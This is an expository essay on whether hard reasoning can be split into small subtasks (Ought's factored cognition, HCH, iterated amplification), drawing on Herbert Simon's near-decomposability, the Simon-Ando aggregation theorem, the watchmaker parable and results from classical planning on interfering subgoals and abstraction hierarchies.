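# Near-Decomposability and Hierarchy as Conditions for Factored Cognition

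## What is factored cognition, and what does it assume?

Factored cognition is the proposal to do difficult thinking by dividing it into many small tasks and giving each to a person or an AI model that sees only a little of the whole. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was developing the idea by 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, defines it as reasoning broken down into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The tasks are only "mostly" independent because tasks that had nothing to do with each other would not add up to an answer.

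Factored cognition splits a big job among contributors who each know unusually little about the whole. In an office, the manager who divides a job usually keeps all of it in mind, and colleagues can ask each other questions informally. Factored cognition does without both. Its contributors, in the words of a progress update from Ought (2018), "don't know the big picture". Ought left open whether serious thinking can be done this way, asking "How decomposable is cognitive work?" The answer might vary with the kind of problem and with how capable the finished system has to be.

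### Workspaces and pointers

In Ought's 2018 design, each solver (the person or model that handles one piece) has a workspace containing a question and a scratchpad. The solver can write on the scratchpad, send a reply, or ask a subquestion, which opens another workspace for another solver. That solver can ask subquestions too, so a tree of questions and answers forms below the original question. A budget keeps the tree finite. A solver who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget the helper may use, and whatever the helper uses is deducted from the solver's own budget.

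Each solver works for a short time, typically 15 minutes, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Someone who thinks about a problem for a month builds up hunches and half-formed ideas that they never write down. A solver doesn't have time for that, so anything the system has learned must be written down in some workspace. Ought worried about waiting times, because a solver who waits an hour for a helper's answer can spend that hour thinking. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* favours stopping the clock and, when the answer arrives, bringing in a different worker who has only the notes in the workspace to go on.

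The taxonomy, from March 2018, includes a worked example for the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The solver asks one helper for 300 × 5019, which is 1,505,700, and another for 50 × 5019, which is 250,950. A third helper adds these two results to the remaining 1 × 5019, and the solver replies with 1,761,669. Either of the first two helpers could have split its problem again. The first, for example, could have split it into 300 × 5000 and 300 × 19.

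Ought arrived at this arrangement by way of simpler ones. Let $H$ be a worker with 15 minutes, and let $f(x, n)$ be a procedure that tackles task $x$ with at most $n$ calls to such workers. The simplest procedure asks once and takes what comes back:

$$f(x, n) = H(x)$$

It solves only what one person can do in 15 minutes. A relay does better. With three workers it is

$$f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, \text{"init"})))$$

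where the number counts the calls that remain and each worker starts from the partial answer of the one before. Total thinking time now grows with $n$, though everything a worker passes on has to fit into notes that the next one can read in time. The third procedure, recursion, gives each worker the power to call further workers, up to an overall limit:

$$f(x, n) = H(x, H_{\text{limit } n})$$

The multiplication above is an instance of it.

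So far every question and answer has to be short enough to type and read. That rules out even a simple task such as sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could give the list to the first solver. Ought solves this with pointers, which are references to objects that a solver can pass along without reading them. If the first solver puts brackets around the numbers in "300 * 5019", the next one receives a question about "#1 * #2". That solver can open #2 and find 5019, or leave it closed and ask another helper whether #1 equals 1. A solver can be given a whole novel in the same way. The first pointer opens to a sentence or two, along with a second pointer to the rest of the book.

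Pointers let the system handle an object of any size, but they don't increase how much one solver can take in. Solvers still have to read the novel a few sentences at a time, and if the reason for a character's decision lies in forty scattered hints, some solver has to combine those hints or other solvers' summaries of them.

### Amplification, HCH and the case for small steps

Ought introduces the larger ambition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers appear at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of the person. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the second level has 10,000. Repeating this without end gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is a human who can consult copies of themselves, each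 of whom can do the same. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano's iterated amplification is a plan for approximating it. A model learns to imitate a person, the person then gets the model as a fast assistant, a second model learns to imitate the person with the assistant, and so on. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) points out that this approximation has a limit. An HCH tree could play perfect chess by exploring every possible line of play, but a trained model could not, because it has to answer in far less time than the tree would take.

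Factored cognition was attractive because it lets people supervise how a system reasons. Developers who train a system only on its results see whether the results are good but learn little about how the system reached them. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts such outcome-based systems with process-based ones, in which people understand how the task divides and supervise the individual steps of reasoning. Some questions leave little alternative to supervising the process. Nobody can check a forecast for the 2050s against its outcome today, but a person can check whether a step in the argument for it is sound. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) therefore treats breaking long tasks into short ones, each meaningful by itself, as the fundamental problem for a process-based system. Once tasks are broken up this way, people can demonstrate how to do the short ones and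 correct the models that try them.

Ought never took this as a guarantee of good behaviour. Its taxonomy includes a case in which every solver can act sensibly on what is in the workspace while the computation as a whole goes wrong, and no solver is in a position to notice. The proposed fix was a command that gives a solver a pointer to the entire tree, so that helpers can inspect it. But inspecting a huge computation this way is itself a hard problem to break into small pieces, and Ought conceded that the fix might need the ability it was supposed to provide.

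### The factored cognition hypothesis

The plan works only if problems can be divided into easier ones. Harth, who worked independently of Ought, wrote a series of essays on this condition. The *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020) explains that Ought mostly ran experiments, while Harth drew on mathematics and the way people think. The guide that precedes the series informally states the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that every question divides into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, and that those subquestions divide in turn until a smart human can answer each one in 15 minutes.

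In iterated amplification, the hypothesis has to hold at every level of difficulty. Suppose the current model can answer very hard questions and a person wants to answer one that is slightly harder. The person must divide it into subquestions that are at most very hard, put them to the model, and combine the model's answers. Harth argues that if questions at even one level can't be divided this way, progress might stop there, however well the method worked on easier questions.

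The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, every question of interest has a suitable tree, in which some chain of explanations leads from the correct answer down to statements that the human can verify. In the stronger form, the people in the tree find a good enough division themselves, without knowing the answer in advance, so that HCH returns the right answer. The weaker form can be true when the stronger is false, because a division may exist that nobody in the tree is clever enough to think of. Geoffrey Irving's debate scheme, a rival proposal, needs roughly the weaker form, because the two AI systems that argue before a human judge must find the division.

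Both forms also depend on who the human is and which questions are of interest. The stronger form depends as well on how much time each solver has and how long the messages can be. Many more problems would qualify if each solver had a week instead of 15 minutes. People agree that some problems divide in this way, but they dispute how many do, and in particular whether these include the ones they most want help with.

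Long multiplication plainly suits factored cognition, because the subquestions and their answers are short and the helpers can work in any order. Ought's example of a doubtful case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has got that far has spent weeks on easier exercises, learning concepts and developing a sense of which approaches tend to work. Most of this knowledge is not written down, so a solver who is given only the problem and 15 minutes to work on it doesn't have it. Somebody could try to write it down, but the notes would have to be short enough to absorb in a few minutes and still replace several weeks of practice. Ought admitted that it was not clear how to do this, and put textbook problems on its list of challenges.

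Whether a task can be divided depends on how much a solver must know about the rest of the work to do one step well, not on the task's size. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes far more steps than a typical textbook exercise, but it can still be divided.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) shows a similar contrast across nine language models, ranging from a 494-million-parameter model small enough to run locally to a frontier model. All nine scored the same on the subtasks produced by dividing a task, but on the one task that did not divide, the score still depended on the model's strength. The equal scores are partly due to the method, which extracts whatever has a fixed, rule-governed answer and makes it correct by construction, leaving a weak model less to get wrong. A single undivided task is also weak evidence about undividable tasks in general.

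### Subproblem, context, interface, coupling

A subproblem is a part of a problem that a separate solver works on and whose answer helps solve the whole. The solver's context is everything the solver can see while working on the subproblem. For the helper who multiplies 300 by 5019, the context is a single line, while an adequate context for the textbook problem might be half the book plus the exercises.

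The interface between two parts is the information that passes between them. It is narrow when that information is short compared with the work that produced it. For example, a solver might spend 15 minutes checking whether a contract allows early termination and then return one word. The interface is wide when the next solver needs most of what the last one learned, which makes weeks of mathematical study hard to divide among solvers.

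Coupling is the degree to which the right answer to one part of a problem depends on what is chosen in another. The product of 300 and 5019 is 1,505,700 whatever the other helpers do, so there is no coupling. But if one solver picks the flights for a holiday and another picks the hotel while the dates are still open, the best choice of each depends on the other. Fixing the dates first would remove most of that dependence. Coupling therefore depends on how a problem is divided as much as on the problem itself.

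Software that runs language models as agents now routinely divides tasks this way. *EffGen* (2026), a system for small models, estimates how complex a request is and splits it into subtasks if the estimate is above a set threshold. Each subtask has a description, a list of the other subtasks whose output it needs, and a specification of its own output, which amounts to a written interface. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way arrows without loops, so two subtasks can never wait for each other. The holiday with open dates can't be represented this way until someone decides which choice comes first or adds a subtask that sets the dates.

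Factored cognition is easily confused with voting, in which many solvers answer the same question and the most common answer is chosen. Voting does not divide the problem, so every voter needs the whole context. It protects against slips, provided that the voters do not all make the same one, but it does not supply knowledge they all lack. A hundred newcomers with 15 minutes each could not make up for not knowing the first half of the textbook by voting. The two methods do combine well. A large tree gives many solvers the chance to make a mistake, and Ought noted that reliability would have to grow along with capability. Several solvers could answer each subquestion and vote on it, which would make the individual answers more dependable.

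## What is a nearly decomposable system?

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Such a system lies between a long multiplication, whose parts don't affect each other at all, and a holiday with open dates, whose parts affect each other a great deal.

Most of the paper is about hierarchy, which Simon defines unusually broadly. His hierarchies are systems of related subsystems, each made of further subsystems, down to a lowest level that the observer chooses not to divide. No part needs authority over any other. A book is a hierarchy of chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences. A company is also a hierarchy, but its organisation chart is a poor guide to its parts, so Simon would rather identify them by recording who talks to whom and looking for clusters. A diamond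 is a hierarchy too, but a very flat one, because it divides directly into an enormous number of carbon atoms.

A hierarchy is not automatically nearly decomposable. Simon first claims near-decomposability only for "at least some kinds" of hierarchy, but he drops the qualification when he sums up. The qualification is worth keeping, because organizing a problem under headings and subheadings does not change how strongly its parts are coupled.

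### Heat in a building

Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

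Simon concludes from this that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way. For example, a room's temperature next week depends on the overall temperature of the room next door, and hardly at all on which of that room's cubicles is warm.

A building with two rooms of two cubicles is small enough to work out in full. Call the cubicles $A_1$ and $A_2$ in one room and $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the other. Heat passes at a rate of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room, and at 0.01 per hour through the wall between facing cubicles ($A_1$ with $B_1$, $A_2$ with $B_2$). The rates form a table with a row and a column for each cubicle:

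$$\begin{pmatrix} \cdot & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & \cdot & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & \cdot & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 1 & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

The large numbers all lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Everything outside the blocks is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, here 0.01. Simon calls a matrix with this pattern nearly decomposable. Each cubicle's temperature then follows an equation such as

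$$\frac{dA_1}{dt} = (A_2 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_1 - A_1)$$

The four equations have four natural rates of decay: 0, 0.02, 2 and 2.02 per hour. The building's average temperature has a rate of 0 because no heat escapes. The difference between the two rooms' average temperatures decays at 0.02. Temperature differences within the rooms decay at 2 if the warm cubicles face each other, and at 2.02 if each warm cubicle faces a cool one.

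Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in the first room and 20 and 0 in the second. The difference inside each room is 20 degrees, and the room averages, 20 and 10, are 10 degrees apart. After $t$ hours the difference inside each room is $20e^{-2t}$ and the difference between the averages is $10e^{-0.02t}$. After two hours they are about 0.4 and 9.6 degrees. The difference inside each room halves every 21 minutes, while the difference between the averages halves about every 35 hours.

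Weak links can be left out of a short-run calculation, but they determine where the system ends up. A calculation that treated each room as sealed would be wrong by only 0.2 degrees after two hours. After 100 hours it would still predict 20 and 10 degrees, but the rooms would be at 15.7 and 14.3.

After two hours, one thermometer per room is enough. To predict the first room's temperature for the rest of the week, an observer needs only one number from the second room, its temperature. The interface between the rooms is narrow because this number captures everything about the second room that still affects the first, however much has happened inside it.

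The result looks slightly better than it otherwise would because the building is symmetric, with every cubicle having the same contact with the other room. Suppose instead that heat could pass only between $A_2$, which starts at 10 degrees, and $B_1$, which starts at 20. For the first 21 minutes, heat would flow into the first room even though that room is warmer on average, so an observer who knew only the room averages would get the direction wrong. The mistake would hardly matter, because so little heat would pass in that time that the lasting error in each room's average would be about 0.05 degrees.

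### What Simon and Ando proved

Simon and the economist Albert Ando published the mathematics a year before the famous paper. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems combined, a set of independent subsystems and an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. Ando and Simon wanted to know when an economist may study one market and ignore its weak links to the rest of the economy.

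Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem for a random walker who hops between states with fixed probabilities. Split the states into two groups and write the hopping probabilities as

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} P_{11} & P_{12} \\ P_{21} & P_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

where $P_{12}$ and $P_{21}$ hold the chances of crossing from one group to the other. Let $x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t)$ list the probabilities of finding the walker in each state of the two groups. Now choose how much error is acceptable. If the crossing probabilities are small enough, there is a time $T$ before which each group can be treated as if it were alone:

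$$x_1(t) \approx x_1(0)\,P_{11}^{\,t}, \qquad x_2(t) \approx x_2(0)\,P_{22}^{\,t}$$

After $T$, the probabilities within a group keep a fixed profile $v_i$, and only the group's total still changes:

$$x_i(t) \approx x_{i,\text{tot}}(t)\,v_i$$

The totals follow a small system of their own, with one variable per group.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same two stages by raising the matrix to increasing powers. The rows within each diagonal block become identical early on, so the walker's position no longer depends on where in the group it started, only on which group. The rows within the remaining blocks become identical much later. A group's total is therefore a good enough report after the first stage, because the details it leaves out have disappeared.

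A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee this by itself. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the accuracy of the approximation depends both on the strongest coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves, such as how close each one is to splitting into smaller groups. If the partition between $A_1$ and $A_2$ were as thick as the wall between the rooms, the first room would not have a single temperature after two hours. A part must settle quickly relative to how fast the other parts disturb it. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, concludes that whether two parts are independent depends on the length of time considered.

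Applying the theorem also requires knowing the whole system because, as Yu and colleagues point out, how weak the coupling must be can depend on every number inside the blocks. Every state must belong to exactly one group, and even the slowest group must settle faster than anything leaks between groups. They see little reason for a large, untidy network to be so regular. Their own measure scores one group at a time by how long a random walker stays inside it and how thoroughly the walker mixes there. It lets groups overlap and leaves some states in no group.

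They tested this on a standard model of a power network, built from three copies of a smaller network with a few extra connections. When they replaced one of the three copies with a single variable, the simplified model closely matched the full simulation. When they instead divided the network arbitrarily into two connected pieces and replaced one with a single variable, the simplified model was badly wrong. Whether a single variable could stand for part of the network therefore depended on where they divided it.

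### The watchmakers

The theorem describes how nearly decomposable systems behave but doesn't explain why we should expect them to exist. Simon explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora answers the telephone, only the subassembly in hand falls apart, so Hora prospers while Tempus loses the shop.

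Simon supposes a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and estimates that Tempus will need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. He multiplies three ratios to get this figure. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses about five. Tempus completes only 44 in a million attempted assemblies, while Hora completes nine in ten.

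The sum can be done exactly. Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, gives the expected number of trials before an unbroken run of successes, in agreement with the older textbook result. If $p$ is the chance of interruption and $q = 1 - p$, the expected number of steps to assemble $n$ parts without a break is

$$\frac{1 - q^n}{p\,q^n}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111 assemblies. Hora's advantage is about 2,000-fold, half of Simon's figure. His is higher because he counts five parts for every attempt Hora makes, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten parts.

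A factor of two does no harm to a parable. The result depends much more heavily on how often the telephone rings:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Without interruptions, Hora takes 1,110 steps to build a watch and Tempus takes 1,000, because Hora must also join subassemblies. If the telephone rang less than about once per 4,800 parts, Tempus would be faster. Dividing a job adds a fixed amount of work, so it helps only if something would otherwise destroy unfinished work.

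In Ought's design for factored cognition, solvers lose whatever they have not written down when their 15 minutes end. Simon's watchmaker parable is a good argument for stopping at points where a partial result can stand by itself, but it doesn't show that such points exist. Simon gives Hora a design with stable subassemblies. If the watches had held together only once the last part was in, both watchmakers would have gone out of business.

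Simon's own interest was in evolution. He argued that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so most complex things in nature should be hierarchies, because only hierarchies have had time to evolve. He warned readers not to take the numbers in this argument seriously. Forty years later, Simon (2002) argued in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others under mutation and natural selection.

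### How common are they?

Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and the smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the fewer there are. But he thought such systems were common in nature, and far more typical than systems in which everything affects everything else about equally. In chemistry, for example, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds between molecules have energies of about 10. If $\varepsilon$ is set just below the strength of a covalent bond, the matrix of bonds divides into blocks, each of which is a molecule.

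Simon generalised this into the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. For example, a thousand quantities make 499,500 pairs. If they fall into a hundred blocks of ten, a description need only cover the 4,500 pairs inside the blocks and the 4,950 pairs of blocks, which together are less than 2% of the original number.

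This is a hypothesis about the world, which Simon supported with examples rather than a proof. He also left open how far the world really is hierarchical and how far people just fail to notice the parts that are not.

In an economy, most industries trade heavily with a few others and little with the rest, so a table of the flows between them looks nearly decomposable. Simon himself pointed out that household consumption is an exception, because households buy from almost every industry. He thought the idea of decomposability needed only a slight modification to allow for this.

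That may be too relaxed, because one widely connected part can spoil the block structure, as the four-cubicle building shows. If we add a shared corridor that exchanges heat with all four cubicles at a rate of 1 per hour, and change nothing else, heat can go round the wall between the rooms. The difference between the room averages then decays at 1.02 per hour instead of 0.02, so it halves in 41 minutes instead of 35 hours. Differences inside the rooms decay at 3 per hour, so a room now settles only about three times faster than its neighbour can disturb it, compared with a hundred times faster before.

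Fixing what the parts share can sometimes make them nearly independent again. If a thermostat held the corridor at a known temperature, the rooms would hardly affect each other, just as fixing the dates first makes it possible to choose the flights and the hotel separately. But somebody has to be able to fix the temperature, and to choose it sensibly before knowing what the rooms need.

Paul Cilliers raises a more general doubt in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity*. He accepts that complex systems have hierarchical structure and admires Simon's case for it, but calls the hope that the connections cutting across the hierarchy matter less "a little optimistic". Those connections are nonlinear, meaning their effects need not be proportional to their causes, and nobody can predict in general what they will do. The original theorem covers only linear systems.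 Fisher (1963) obtained similar long-run results in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* for one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices in a growing economy. Such results can therefore hold in some nonlinear systems, but this is far from a general answer to Cilliers.

### From temperatures to problems

Simon and Ando's theorem is about quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. The parts of a question have no quantity, such as temperature, that moves towards equilibrium while a solver waits. Simon was careful about this when he offered his theories to other sciences. He wrote that they might have relevance there, but that "application would be too strong a term".

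In the analogy with factored cognition, a room is a subproblem, the heat exchanged inside it is a solver's work, the wall is the limit on what solvers can tell each other, and the thermometer reading is the answer a solver sends back. The analogy fails in at least two ways.

A weak link in the building has only a small effect for a long time, but a link in a problem that hardly ever matters can determine the whole answer when it does. Suppose that one solver reads the first half of a contract and another reads the second half. The halves may be almost unrelated, except that a sentence on page 90 cancels the termination right granted on page 4. The coupling is tiny by any average measure, yet a solver who ignores it gets the answer completely wrong.

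Anyone measuring the building also knows in advance that a room's average temperature is the right thing to report, because heat evens out within the room. A solver who has spent 15 minutes on half a contract has to decide what information the rest of the system will need, usually without knowing what the other solvers have found. A warm cubicle soon cools to the temperature of its room, but the details left out of the solver's report are still in the contract, and any of them may turn out to matter.

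Simon noticed something similar in drawings. People asked to draw a face start with the outline, add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then fill in each feature. This kind of hierarchy records how the main parts relate and the details within each part, but not how a detail of one part relates to a detail of another. Simon observes that untrained people's drawings tend to lose that information.

Applying the theorem to problems would therefore require showing that the best answer to each part changes little when the other parts change, and that a short message can convey whatever influence remains. Simon connected systems to problems through search rather than heat, using the example of a safe whose dials click when they reach the right number.

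## When do subgoals make a problem easier?

Simon's safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations faces $100^{10}$ of them, and on average must try about half, which is fifty billion billion. But if the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can turn one dial until it clicks and then go on to the next. That takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

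The dials are uncoupled in both safes, but the defective safe's clicks let a burglar judge each dial alone. Ten burglars with one dial each could open that safe even faster than one burglar. They would gain almost nothing from dividing the dials of the silent safe, because none of them could learn anything about their own dial until all ten were right. Dividing a problem can therefore be useless even when its parts are completely uncoupled, if nobody can recognise a right answer to one part.

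Simon compared the clicks that reveal a safe's correct dial settings to the watchmaker's stable subassemblies, since a solver who can recognise a partial result as progress does not have to find it again. He also warned that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because it treats all combinations as equally likely.

### What the saving depends on

In most problems a solver makes a series of choices. If there are $b$ choices at each step and the solution is $d$ steps long, a blind search has to consider about $b^d$ sequences. If the problem instead has $k$ independent subgoals of equal depth, the solver can search for each one separately, and the cost falls to about

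$$k \times b^{d/k}$$

With three choices per step and a solution of 12 steps, the numbers are:

| Subgoals | Steps to each | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,458 |
| 3 | 4 | 243 |
| 4 | 3 | 108 |
| 6 | 2 | 54 |

One split gives most of the reduction in search if it falls near the middle. Splitting off the easy parts of a problem does little if the hard part stays whole. For example, three subgoals that need ten steps, one step and one step still require searching 59,055 sequences, nearly all of them for the ten-step subgoal.

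The formula makes two assumptions that can fail: that reaching one subgoal never spoils another, and that the separate solutions add up to about the same $d$ steps as the direct one.

### Subgoals that interfere

Problems are often hard because their goals interfere with each other. Lipovetzky and Geffner show in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many standard test problems for planning programs are easy when the goal is a single fact, such as one package being in one place. The full problems require several such facts to be true at once.

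In 1987, the computer scientist Richard Korf classified subgoals by how they interfere with each other. Independent subgoals don't affect each other, so separate solvers can work on them at the same time. *Macro-Operators* (Korf 1985) defines subgoals as serializable if a solver can achieve them in at least one order without ever having to violate an earlier one. For example, someone who puts on socks before shoes doesn't have to take the socks off again. With non-serializable subgoals, the solver has to undo finished work whichever order it tries.

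The standard example of interference is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER built towers of toy blocks in the early 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which suggests two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Here is what happens when the arm finishes one subgoal as directly as it can before starting the other:

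| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoing) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (undoing) | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

The shortest plan clears A, which is work towards "A on B", then puts B on C, and only then returns to A.

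One order does work. A solver could start with "B on C" by moving C to the table and then putting B on it, and would not have to undo anything. But a solver told only to put B on C has no reason to move C first, because both blocks are free and one move is enough.

Solvers who see only their own piece need a stricter condition than the existence of a good order. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* uses such a condition. Two subgoals are trivially serializable for a given kind of plan if every plan of that kind for one of them can be extended into a plan for both. If solvers aren't allowed to undo each other's work, the block subgoals fail this test, because the obvious one-move plan for "B on C" buries A.

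Korf argues that the choice of subgoals causes the trouble, not the blocks. Adding a third subgoal, "C on the table", removes the trouble. The arm can then build from the bottom up, finishing each subgoal in turn, which gives the three-move plan. So a bad division of a problem does not prove that the problem has no good one. But whoever adds the missing subgoal has to look at the whole tower to see that it is needed.

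Programs can sometimes find a good order for subgoals automatically. In *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, Koehler and Hoffmann (2011) describe a method that puts one goal before another if achieving them in the reverse order would mean undoing finished work. Without this ordering, their planner could stack 12 blocks in under five minutes but needed more than 15 minutes for 13. With it, the planner stacked 40 blocks in under five minutes.

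Koehler and Hoffmann prove, however, that deciding whether one goal should precede another is in general as hard as solving the original planning problem. Their program therefore uses quick tests that miss some of the orderings. They also cite Tom Bylander's result that recognising serializable subgoals is similarly hard. So no quick method can be relied on to find the right order every time.

### Rubik's cube and subgoals that must be broken

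Placing the pieces of a Rubik's cube one at a time involves non-serializable subgoals, because placing the next piece generally means moving the ones already in place. Korf observed in 1985 that every published method for the cube violated earlier subgoals at least temporarily.

The cube also lacks anything like a click, because seeing that a corner is in place doesn't help a person judge how much work is left. Korf calculated the exact distance from the solution for all 3,674,160 arrangements of the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, and compared it with four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces already in their right positions. None of the four helped, since for almost every score the average distance was within 10% of the overall average of 8.76 moves. The main exception was the arrangements that looked closest to finished, which were further away than average.

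One set of subgoals does work in order, where each subgoal is to get one move closer to solving the cube. Korf mentions this set but puts it aside, because a solver couldn't tell whether a move had achieved such a subgoal without a brute-force search or an exhaustive table.

Korf's answer was to store macros, fixed sequences of moves that a solver treats as a single step. A macro may disturb pieces already in place, but by the end it restores them and places one more. A table holds one column of macros for each subgoal, and the solver applies one macro from each column in turn. The number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of arrangements they cover is the product, the same relationship as in the clicking safe.

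With the table, someone who knows nothing about the rest of the cube can place the next piece correctly. Moves still disturb finished pieces, so a program had to search outward from the solved cube, tracking every finished piece, to find sequences that restore what they break. The solutions are also longer than necessary, in the worst case by a factor equal to the number of subgoals. The table is worth building despite this because it works for every scramble, but a similar table would not be worth building for a problem that somebody needs to solve only once.

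### Planning in outline first

A solver can also divide a problem by level of detail, making a rough plan and then treating each step as a subproblem. ABSTRIPS, a planner that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, ranked the conditions for each action by importance. It first made a plan that met only the most important conditions, then brought in the others and filled in the gaps. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, give the example of someone travelling from Toronto to Sydney who settles the flights first and leaves local transport for later.

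Craig Knoblock's *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning in levels can reduce an exponential search to a linear one. This is because, in the formula above, $d/k$ stays constant if a longer problem has more pieces of the same size, so the number of sequences to search grows only in proportion to $k$. With three choices per step and four steps to each subgoal, a 24-step problem requires searching 486 sequences instead of 282 billion. Knoblock's paper also notes that the assumptions behind this result would be hard to guarantee in general.

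A planner loses some of the gain whenever it has to go back and change the outline. Suppose the traveller books a flight that lands after the last train has left. The traveller can keep the outline if taxis run all night, but otherwise has to choose another flight and plan the local journey again. A planner never has to backtrack like this if it can fill in every abstract plan without revising it, a condition that Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named the downward refinement property.

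*The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that planners can rarely guarantee this condition in actual domains, which is why Bacchus and Yang also studied the case where an abstract plan can be filled in only with some probability. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being filled in, independently of the others, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. If the chance per step is 50%, the chance for the whole plan is about 0.1%.

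Several weaker guarantees are easier to obtain, but they don't assure a solver that the outline it has already committed to can be completed. Yang and colleagues prove for their planner that if a detailed plan exists, then so does an abstract plan, or outline, with a similar structure. The planner can therefore give up early when it finds no outline, but an outline it does find may still not lead to a detailed plan.

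*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) describes conditions under which the stronger guarantee holds. A planner can then choose how to carry out each high-level action independently, one by one, and the pieces are certain to fit together without backtracking. This is very close to what factored cognition needs, since each solver could choose freely how to do its own step. But the guarantee holds only for an abstraction already shown to be sound, and showing this requires an exact description of what every action does at both levels, which a solver dividing up a research question doesn't have.

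### When the pieces add up to too much

Even when every outline can be filled in, the resulting plan may be much longer than necessary. Koehler and Hoffmann found a mild case of this in a tyre-changing problem. Their planner grouped the goals so that all the wheels went on before any of the nuts were tightened, so it had to jack up the hubs, lower them and later jack them up again. For two tyres, the planner without any help found a plan of 30 actions in 17.5 seconds. With the ordering, a filter for irrelevant information and the goals taken one at a time, it found a plan of 34 actions in a third of a second, a speedup well worth the four extra actions.

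Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) proved in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* that abstraction can make planning far less efficient. Their later *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* explains that Knoblock's method of generating abstractions can speed up planning exponentially in some cases, but in others it leads to solutions exponentially longer than the best one. In those cases the condition on length fails, because the separate solutions no longer add up to anything like $d$ steps, and the saving in the formula disappears.

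This can happen without anyone revising the outline. Suppose a person can light a lamp either by turning on the last of 20 switches or by walking 30 steps to a fuse box and pulling a lever. All the switches start off. The person can flip the first switch at any time, but can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. In an outline that leaves out this rule, flipping the last switch is one action, while walking to the box and pulling the lever is two. A planner that prefers short outlines therefore chooses the switch. It can fill in the steps of this plan, but they include 524,288 flips, and each extra switch would double that number.

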